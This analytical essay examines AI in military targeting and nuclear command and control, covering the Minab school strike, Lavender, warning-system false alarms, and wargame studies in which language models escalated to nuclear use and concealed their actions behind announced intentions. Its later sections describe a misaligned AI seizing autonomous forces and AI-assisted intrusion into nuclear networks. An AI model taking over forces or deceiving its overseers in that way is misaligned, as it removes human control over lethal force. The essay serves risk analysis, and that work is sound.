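On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

American planners had used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Maven compares military databases with public information to propose targets, matches targets with available weapons, and assesses the damage afterwards. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Usually, intelligence staff compile possible targets and lists of places not to hit, a lawyer advises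 the commander, and planners turn the result into orders.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

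Stale data is therefore the best-supported cause, but the age of the satellite images doesn't fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up and around the time the analyst spotted the change, so it may well have shown that the building was no longer part of the base. People had the chance to correct the record and either didn't or corrected it in the wrong place.

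What Maven got wrong is less clear. Bloomberg reported that it recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. That would be a failure of the whole system, but no public evidence shows that the software misread correct information. It seems to have passed on a false record. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon review, whose investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The headline goes further than these findings. Accounts also conflict over the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was connected to Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Defense One describes it as an interface that helps people use Maven's other parts and does not itself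 recommend targets.

The Pentagon has not publicly answered these questions. It opened its investigation in March. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing it to publish the results. The results were still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

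If Petraeus is right, the strike had the human approval that policy demands. The approval didn't help because the people involved relied on the same record as the machine. American doctrine includes a separate, optional step called target vetting to check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether the command used this step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

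Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven let planners move from proposing targets to selecting them faster than people could validate each step. This is plausible given the scale of the attack, since one team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each. But much of the work was done before the war, and the false entry had gone uncorrected for years when there was no time pressure. A slower campaign using the same database could have hit the same building. AI probably made the mistake more likely in another way, by reducing the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues report that one Army unit with Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

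### Lavender and the error rate that commanders accept

In both American cases, someone failed to notice an error. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members, is partly about whether commanders knew the error rate and accepted it. According to Keating's summary, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* originally alleged that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, even though evidence showed that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

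Other early reports said soldiers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was likely incorrect, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack. Their correction is not a full defence, since they make it in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside.

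Lavender made errors in both accounts, but the accounts differ on how people failed. Its data may also have been wrong, and no public inquiry has separated errors in the data from errors made by the system. If soldiers approved names without looking, the human failure was in the checking, and more time and evidence might have saved lives. But if commanders knowingly set a low standard, innocent people would die even if soldiers applied that standard perfectly. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 people who should not be on it, and a commander who approves the whole list has accepted that. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a commander who tolerates many errors has little reason to require careful checking.

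Somebody has to choose how strong the evidence must be before an automated warning system reports an attack. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. People may set the threshold years before a crisis, and the officer who later approves a warning may not know what they chose.

### What an approver needs in order to disagree

The American government had correct evidence in both the ship case and the Minab case. Someone re-examined the evidence about the ship before acting, but the analyst's note about the school stayed in a tool that the planners didn't use. A safeguard needs to bring such evidence to the person who gives approval, and give that person time and a reason to look at it.

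Palantir, the Pentagon's supplier, has changed Maven so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. If the public map was right, this comparison might have saved the school by exposing the mistake in the military database. Software that only rereads the same database would have repeated the mistake.

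How a machine presents its advice also affects whether people trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, and that the best designs push people to verify an output for themselves. The sensor checks that Strategic Air Command introduced after the false alarms of 1980 were a crude form of such verification.

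IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate both the Minab strike and the aborted boarding. Investigators could find out which checks people skipped, and whether the check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship was required by procedure or happened by chance.

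A nuclear command could also test this safeguard by feeding officers false warnings in exercises and counting how many they catch. However, officers who know they are in an exercise have reason to look for a trick, so they would probably catch more false warnings than they would during ordinary duty. Testing them without their knowledge would give a better figure, but it would mean putting simulated attacks into a live warning system, which is how the false alarm of November 1979 began.

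## AI in nuclear warning and advice

The number of machine errors that nuclear command officers will have to catch depends on how much of the work governments give to AI. Little about this is public, and discussions often mix systems already in use with research, purchasing plans and speeches.

### What states are adopting

| Use | Country | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection and tracking of launches, with people interpreting the results | States with warning networks | In service |
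| AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers | United States | Under way |
| Machine learning to remove false missile tracks | United States | In development in 2024 |
| AI that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile threats | United States | Pentagon invited bids in 2026 |
| Software that merges readings from several warning sensors | China | Published research |
| Machine learning in Perimeter | Russia | No public evidence |
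| A language model that drafts nuclear options for a leader | Any | Speculation |

The United States is the only country where outsiders can follow the subject in any detail. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command offered both opportunities and risks. Revisiting that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work is cybersecurity, which is very different from warning a president of a missile attack.

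US Strategic Command sounds more enthusiastic about AI. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*. He listed the two as separate efforts, so his remark doesn't establish that the Pentagon is putting AI into nuclear command. His predecessor, General Cotton, was more direct in 2024, saying that advanced AI would improve deterrence.

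Correll also said that decisions made now would serve the country for 50 to 70 years. That is plausible, given how long the last generation of equipment stayed in use. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has only just retired the last two satellites of a missile-warning constellation from the 1970s and is preparing to field a replacement. Even if the new network starts with little AI, engineers will have decades to add more.

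Some of the groundwork for using AI in nuclear warning exists. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to work out whether it is a missile, according to Agahi. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to build something more ambitious. The invitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated assessment of space and missile threats. New data would have to reach the user within five seconds, and preferably two. The alerts would carry confidence scores and go to analysts, to people supervising a machine, or into "automated workflows".

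This is a request for bids and it concerns missile threats in general, so it is weak evidence about nuclear command. But a nuclear warning centre needs much the same data, and so does the Golden Dome missile shield. Senior officers see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Software that the Pentagon buys for missile defence could therefore inform nuclear decisions without anyone starting a "nuclear AI" programme.

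China's technical papers and procurement requests don't show what its nuclear forces have in service. Russia hasn't said whether the modernisation of its command system includes machine learning, and even less is public about the other nuclear powers.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, goes further than this evidence, claiming that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Williams relies partly on conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran, where militaries clearly use AI for such work. Her claim is more plausible for the intelligence agencies that inform a nuclear command than for the command itself. Even AI use limited to those agencies is a problem for the broad claim that AI will be kept away from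 nuclear weapons, because a leader's view of an enemy's intentions comes largely from them.

### What better warning software would gain

One argument for adopting AI, which Agahi points out, is that analysts may struggle to process everything their satellites and radars collect in time to identify a threat. Faster software could give a president more time to think, and more accurate software could dismiss false alarms before they reach senior officials.

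Software would probably save only a modest amount of time, because it cannot shorten the ten-minute wait for radar to detect a Russian missile. Allowing for the launch procedure as well, people have about 17 minutes to assess the warning, confer and brief the president. If software saved two of those minutes, a president with eight minutes to decide would have ten, which is a worthwhile gain. The danger is that an impressive assessment from satellite data alone would tempt a leader to skip the radar check, giving up ten minutes and an independent sensor when the software had saved only two minutes.

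Fewer false alarms would also help, but officers might then trust each alarm more than they should. In the invented example of a sensor that raises two false alarms a year, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real. Suppose software removes nine out of ten false alarms without missing any more attacks. With only one false alarm every five years, the system would seem far more dependable to officers, but still only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

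Agahi's main worry is that software may detect a launch correctly but not understand the political situation well enough to judge whether the launch is an attack. This was a decisive weakness in older systems. In 1960, the officer who asked where Khrushchev was used political knowledge that radar could not provide. A language model can read the news and intelligence reports, so the objection is weaker now, but giving software that knowledge creates another difficulty.

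If the software already raises its estimate of the chance of attack in a crisis and lowers it in quiet times, an officer who doesn't know this may adjust for the crisis again. In the earlier example, a single sensor's alarm had a 5% chance of being real during a severe crisis. An officer who counted the crisis twice would put the chance at about 83%. RYAN's reports could have had a similar effect in Moscow, though they at least arrived separately from any satellite alarm.

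DIU's request partly addresses this by requiring transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from. Officers would need that record to apply a two-sensor rule, but they may not have time to read it in a crisis.

Williams is more concerned that the people who build advanced AI generally know little about nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officers and officials know little about AI. She also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to depend on them. She wants every nuclear-armed state to include AI in fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Such reviews suit gradual automation like that of the Patriot missile system, because reviewers would examine the whole system rather than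 the latest upgrade. But she acknowledges that past reviews could assume engineers had tested a technology adequately, which may not be a safe assumption for AI.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to find out what sort of advice the models might give. In the best-known result, from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, though this figure needs some explanation.

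Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries in each game loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne had attached to them.

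The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A side that gained enough territory won immediately, so a country could win by destroying its enemy's cities, and the loser would have no further turn in which to retaliate. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the statement that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction," and another included the statement that all options must be considered because defeat would end the nation's independence.

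Payne gives 95% both as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and as the share with "tactical nuclear use". Both can be right, since each would be 20 games out of 21, but a reader who sees the number in a headline can't tell which share it refers to.

The second figure also covers more than nuclear use, because Payne counted any action with a score of 450 or more. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but a threat to destroy major cities scores 850 and a final warning scores 950, and neither involves firing a weapon. In one game, Claude said it chose the 850 option partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use." Payne mentions three occasions when a country made a strategic threat and nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games, and nobody used one later in those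 games, then 17 of the 21 games (81%) involved actual nuclear use.

An accident rule also complicates the count, because any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. A country that only moved its tactical weapons forward could therefore end up firing one. Each model played a country 14 times, and the table shows the share of those times it reached each level of escalation.

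| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Score of 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Score of 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices, though one of those choices was already a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

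Two other results are more worrying than the 95%, because the counting rule affects them less. First, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started. Second, GPT-5.2 reached a score of 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, and several described a threat to the country's survival. But a real nuclear warning would combine a deadline with a threat to survival, so a model that seemed restrained in ordinary tests might not be restrained during a real warning.

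### The same model with different questions

A larger study from August 2026 had very different results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They had eight American and Chinese models recommend an action from a short list and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

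Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't explain the whole gap. The benchmark used single questions, with no opponent and no territory to win. The rates also have different units, because Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike each time, and the choices were independent, nearly half of such games would include at least one strike. A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring if a staff consults the model throughout a long crisis.

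The benchmark's results on consistency matter more for real advice. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42% of questions. Two officers could ask the same software the same question, and only one of them might be advised to make a nuclear threat or strike. If only one officer asked, nobody would know that the advice could easily have been different.

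Consistency isn't enough to make a model safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the question did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change.

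These findings fit older ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier models in wargames between invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when details of the scenario changed.

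The two newer studies lack that comparison with people, so they can't show that models are more willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons. People playing Payne's game might also have escalated, since that was how to win. The studies also didn't test the systems a government would use. A military would add its own instructions, documents and tools, and its staff would question the output and discard some of it. Singer's objection that no leader would use a model this way is fair but limited. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

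But a leader can receive a machine's advice without asking for it. A staff officer might use a model to draft three options, and any option the model left out would never reach the conference. The simulations give good reason to think that such drafts would depend on phrasing, chance and how the officer described the deadline. They can't show how often the people reading the drafts would notice.

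### Is AI technically unfit?

Singer's technical argument is that AI isn't good enough for nuclear decisions and that governments know it. The argument combines three problems that have been changing at different speeds.

AI's limited capability is the weakest of these reasons to expect caution. AI improved quickly through 2026, and newer models have already replaced those that Payne tested. Even the older models could track an opponent's reputation, predict its next move and plan a deception. Payne's results are alarming partly because the models reasoned well. If governments keep AI out of nuclear command only because it is incompetent, that reason is disappearing.

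Capable software can still be easy to deceive. Its average error rate measures how it handles chance events, such as sunlight on clouds, but an enemy looks for the particular input that fools it. Software that mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack may be fooled by a carefully designed fake every time. Merging the sensors' data also gives the enemy a single program to study instead of several instruments. Two rival countries have little reason to fake attacks on each other, though, because the target might retaliate, and a country planning a real attack would prefer to hide it. Deception is therefore more likely to make a warning system miss an attack than raise a false alarm, unless a third party wants the two countries to fight.

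The objection that no data exist holds for detecting a large nuclear attack but is wrong for the everyday filtering of false alarms. Without recordings of such an attack, nobody can measure how well software would recognise one through jamming, damaged sensors and hundreds of simultaneous launches. But software that dismisses false alarms mostly needs examples of harmless events, which warning networks record constantly.

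The argument is strong again for the alarms that could start a war. The Moon, a test tape, a faulty chip, reflected sunlight and a research rocket each caused a false alarm in a new way. A program trained on the first four would have had no example of the fifth. Officers had no example either, but they could ask whether an attack of that kind made sense. A modern language model might be able to do this too. No published test seems to have compared software with officers on this task, so it is too early to be confident either way.

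### If the machine were better than the officers

Even if the software won such a test, people who also judged warnings would not necessarily only add mistakes. Whether they should stop would depend on how the command combines their judgements with the software's, and on which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

The figures below are invented. Officers alone mistake 5% of the serious false alarms that reach them for real attacks and dismiss 10% of real attacks. The software has much lower rates of both errors. In the last two rows, the command treats a warning as real only if the software and the officers both classify it as real.

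| Who judges the warning | False alarms believed | Real attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 5% | 10% |
| Software alone | 1% | 2% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.05% | 12% |
| Both, but officers accept half of the software's false alarms | 0.5% | 10–12% |

Adding officers who are worse judges than the software makes false alarms much less dangerous, even if the officers defer to the software half the time. The benefit disappears only if they always defer. However, the command also dismisses more real attacks. A country with a secure second strike can accept this, because the first explosions would reveal the mistake and it could still retaliate. A country that fears a decapitation strike might not, and would have a reason to let the software judge alone.

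A more accurate warning system weakens the case for keeping people in charge of judging warnings, mainly in countries whose leaders already feel most pressed for time. It has less effect on the case for letting people decide how to respond to an attack. Software can have a better record than an officer at telling whether missiles are in the air, but whether to kill millions of people in return is not a question of fact, so a warning system's accuracy has no bearing on it.

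A government would also struggle to show that its software had such a record. By the rule of thumb used earlier for accident-free years, engineers would have to test the software on about 300 serious false alarms without an error to be 95% confident that it would mistake fewer than 1 in 100 for real attacks. Only a handful of such alarms are publicly known. Engineers could invent the rest, but they would be testing only for failures they had thought of. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, hadn't anticipated echoes from the Moon.

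## Routes to nuclear war that need no grant of authority

Even if every nuclear-armed state kept the launch decision in human hands, the broad claim could still be false. AI could change what leaders fear, what they believe or how long they have to think, and a person might then order a launch that nobody would otherwise have ordered. It could also help someone break into the networks that inform the decision, or take over conventional forces large enough to start a war.

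### Threats to submarines and mobile missiles

AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers by combining satellite images, sonar and other sensor data faster than human analysts can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear this, or a missile defence that stops every incoming missile, could let one state neutralise another's deterrent.

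The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could make a disarming strike reliable. He makes his case in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would have to destroy almost all of the target country's nuclear weapons at once, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If the target country has 8 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the attacker needs a 99.9% success rate against each target to have a 90% chance of destroying all 108.

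The attacks might not be independent, because one breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose the whole fleet. That would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker still couldn't test the plan on the real target. The defender can also respond with decoys and random movements. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. AI may also help the side that is hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the American military to use AI for deception, among other things.

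A state may act on its fear of such a capability even if nobody has it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes RAND's warning that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." By the formula used earlier for Perimeter, a leader who thinks the country has a 90% chance of being able to retaliate after waiting should launch on a warning only if it is more than 91% likely to be real. If the leader comes to think the chance is only 50%, the threshold falls to 67%. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm from two sensors with slightly overlapping errors was 83% likely to be real. The leader would wait after that alarm under the first belief and launch under the second, even if the enemy's sensors were the same in both cases.

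No public evidence shows that any state can track all of a major rival's submarines and launchers. There is better evidence that states change what they build when they fear for their deterrent. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the Poseidon torpedo. Some responses could be dangerous in themselves. For example, he thinks near-perfect missile defences would encourage states to hide nuclear bombs inside an enemy's country.

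Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The crisis is therefore the weakest step in this route, because the fear does little harm until leaders have some other reason to expect war.

### Preventive war over AI

A state might attack a rival to stop it from winning the AI race, by bombing data centres or chip factories, sabotaging software or assassinating researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. They think it is particularly plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

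The attacking state's leaders would first have to believe that the AI race will be decisive. Some leaders already talk as if it will be. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In AI Frontiers, Singer observes that policymakers tend to treat falling behind in AI as total defeat, even though China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700.

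The leaders would then have to attack a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is the weakest step in the argument. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, and they doubt an attack would reliably end it. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to let American companies build AGI first and then copy it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

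If Fearon is right that AI cannot undo nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state can lose the AI race and still be safe from invasion. But Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the country's arsenal works today but expects a rival's AI to make it useless in three years has a strong reason to act now. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They also warn that an AI race could aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

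Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but states that think the race is decisive have little reason to be open.

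Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers enforce limits on AI development by threatening to attack one another's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Threats might stop a reckless project, but they would also make an attack on a nuclear-armed country's laboratories seem more normal.

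### Less time to decide

Singer argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for older missiles. Singer is right about radar warning, because these weapons fly lower than ballistic missiles and so stay below a radar's horizon for longer. But the argument overstates the overall loss of time, because the weapons fly no faster than ballistic missiles and infrared satellites can still detect the rockets that launch them.

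The formula used earlier for anti-ship missiles gives a rough estimate of the effect. A radar 20 metres above the ground would first detect a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres when it was about 940 kilometres away. At 5 kilometres a second, the glider would arrive just over three minutes later. In a 30-minute flight, a radar near the target would confirm the attack about 27 minutes after launch, too late for an American president to weigh the report and still launch ICBMs before impact. Radars closer to the enemy would detect the glider sooner. Without them, a leader who wanted to launch before impact would have to act on satellite data alone.

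AI's contribution to this problem is modest. Singer credits AI-enabled guidance for the weapons' manoeuvres, but engineers were testing manoeuvring gliders long before modern machine learning. Soviet leaders already feared a very short warning from Pershing II missiles in the 1980s. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a leader must decide before impact, because a leader with secure submarines can wait.

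Singer adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first few days, and officials had time to reject them. AI could also speed up a conventional war until leaders no longer have that time.

A fast conventional campaign could threaten nuclear forces. If AI helps a military strike thousands of targets in a few weeks, some may be radars, air bases or command posts that also serve nuclear weapons, and the other side could mistake the strikes for an attempt to disarm it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation this way, and writes that India "launched such an attack" against Pakistan in 2025. He doesn't identify the target or explain what part AI played, so the case is weak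 evidence about AI. The attack did not lead to nuclear use, which suggests that leaders can tolerate some such attacks, though a longer campaign would be harder to tolerate.

### Forged evidence

AI makes it easy to produce a convincing fake video, voice recording or document, and leaders do fall for fakes. Singer writes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes how a third party could manipulate information to draw two nuclear powers into war with each other.

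A forgery alone is unlikely to cause a launch. A fake video of a missile leaving its silo produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no radar echo, and officials can telephone the other government. The least plausible step in this route is that a leader who believed the forgery would order a launch without support from the warning network.

A forgery becomes more dangerous if it coincides with a false alarm. In the two-sensor example, an alarm in an ordinary year was 5% likely to be real, but leaders would put the chance at 83% if a forgery had convinced them that they were in a severe crisis. Such an alarm happened only once in 50 years, so the chance of one during a week-long scare is about 1 in 2,600. The risk grows if scares are frequent or last for months.

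According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), biased assessments of the American threat contributed to the Soviet Union's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces in 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. AI could make similar fears easier to create, though Fearon expects propaganda to leave people more sceptical and divided rather than united behind one false story. Scepticism could also be dangerous in a crisis, because leaders might dismiss a genuine message that a missile launch was an accident.

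### Intrusion into nuclear networks

An AI system, or a person using one, could break into the networks that inform nuclear decisions. During security tests in 2026, AI models entered real outside systems. Nuclear command systems are much harder to enter because states keep them largely separate from outside networks (air-gapping). Fearon thinks states could air-gap these systems more rigorously and back up encryption with random codes printed on paper.

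An air gap is not a perfect defence. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers that had no internet connection. But an intruder who wanted to cause an American launch would also have to forge valid codes and get crews to turn their keys, so a direct takeover is the least likely form of intrusion. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the officers, although he considers anything close to universal mind control fanciful.

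Misleading leaders would be easier for an intruder than forging a launch order. In November 1979, test data made several command posts display an attack. Officers could now compare such a display with the raw sensor data, so the intruder would have to corrupt that too. An intruder could also get in through intelligence networks, because they draw on outside information. The false report about the Chinese ship circulated without any intrusion.

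A country planning an attack might be tempted to disable its enemy's command network first. Fearon points out that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with strikes on the enemy's weapons. A country whose warning system suddenly failed during a crisis might therefore assume that missiles were coming.

Fearon sees one possible benefit in hidden intrusions. Commanders who suspect that their systems are compromised may be less confident that a complicated attack will work, and so less willing to start one. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite danger. A government that does not know an enemy has compromised its forces lacks this reason for caution, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

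### Autonomous forces under a few people's control

An army of machines could cause a catastrophe without any nuclear weapons. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article from the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) points out that officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order, so a corrupt commander cannot count on everyone below. As autonomous systems replace those people, fewer remain to object, and eventually one person or computer might control a decisive share of a country's forces.

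Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is about a 1% chance that all 20 will obey. With only two officers, there is a 64% chance that both will obey. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but involving fewer people would still leave fewer chances for someone to refuse.

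Torges describes three ways to exploit this concentration of control. A foreign enemy could hack the controlling system, someone inside the government could stage a coup, or an AI system whose goals differ from those of its owners could use the forces against them. In a nuclear-armed state, whoever seized power this way might also gain the nuclear arsenal. A hijacked force could also attack another nuclear power, whose leaders might not believe that the attacking country's government had lost control.

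Militaries have begun to automate on a small scale, with crewed aircraft that each direct a few autonomous drones. None has automated a decisive share of its forces, so the weakest step in the argument is the move from these units to a largely automated force. Torges thinks competition could drive that move, because once one side automates, the other may feel compelled to follow.

States could reduce the danger by borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, such as authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one controller can reach, and requiring more than one person to approve a major operation. Torges expects leaders to welcome the first two, because they protect a commander's control, and to resist the third, because it limits the commander. Caution with nuclear weapons is therefore a model for conventional forces, but governments have less obvious reason to copy the part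 that restrains their own leaders.

### How much AI adds to older causes of war

Most of these routes predate AI. States have long feared surprise attack, fought to stop rivals from growing stronger and believed forgeries. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and others, concludes that such scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND's summary, this is because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk.

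This is a good reason to doubt that AI makes nuclear war probable, but small increases in each part of a risk can still multiply into a larger one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may increase all three at once. If each rose by 20%, the total risk would rise by 73%. Nobody can measure these quantities for nuclear war, so the figure is only an illustration.

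AI could also make war less likely. Kreps argues that mature AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Rendall and colleagues say it could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human decisions. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that better early warning would miss fewer attacks, which would make a first strike less likely to succeed.

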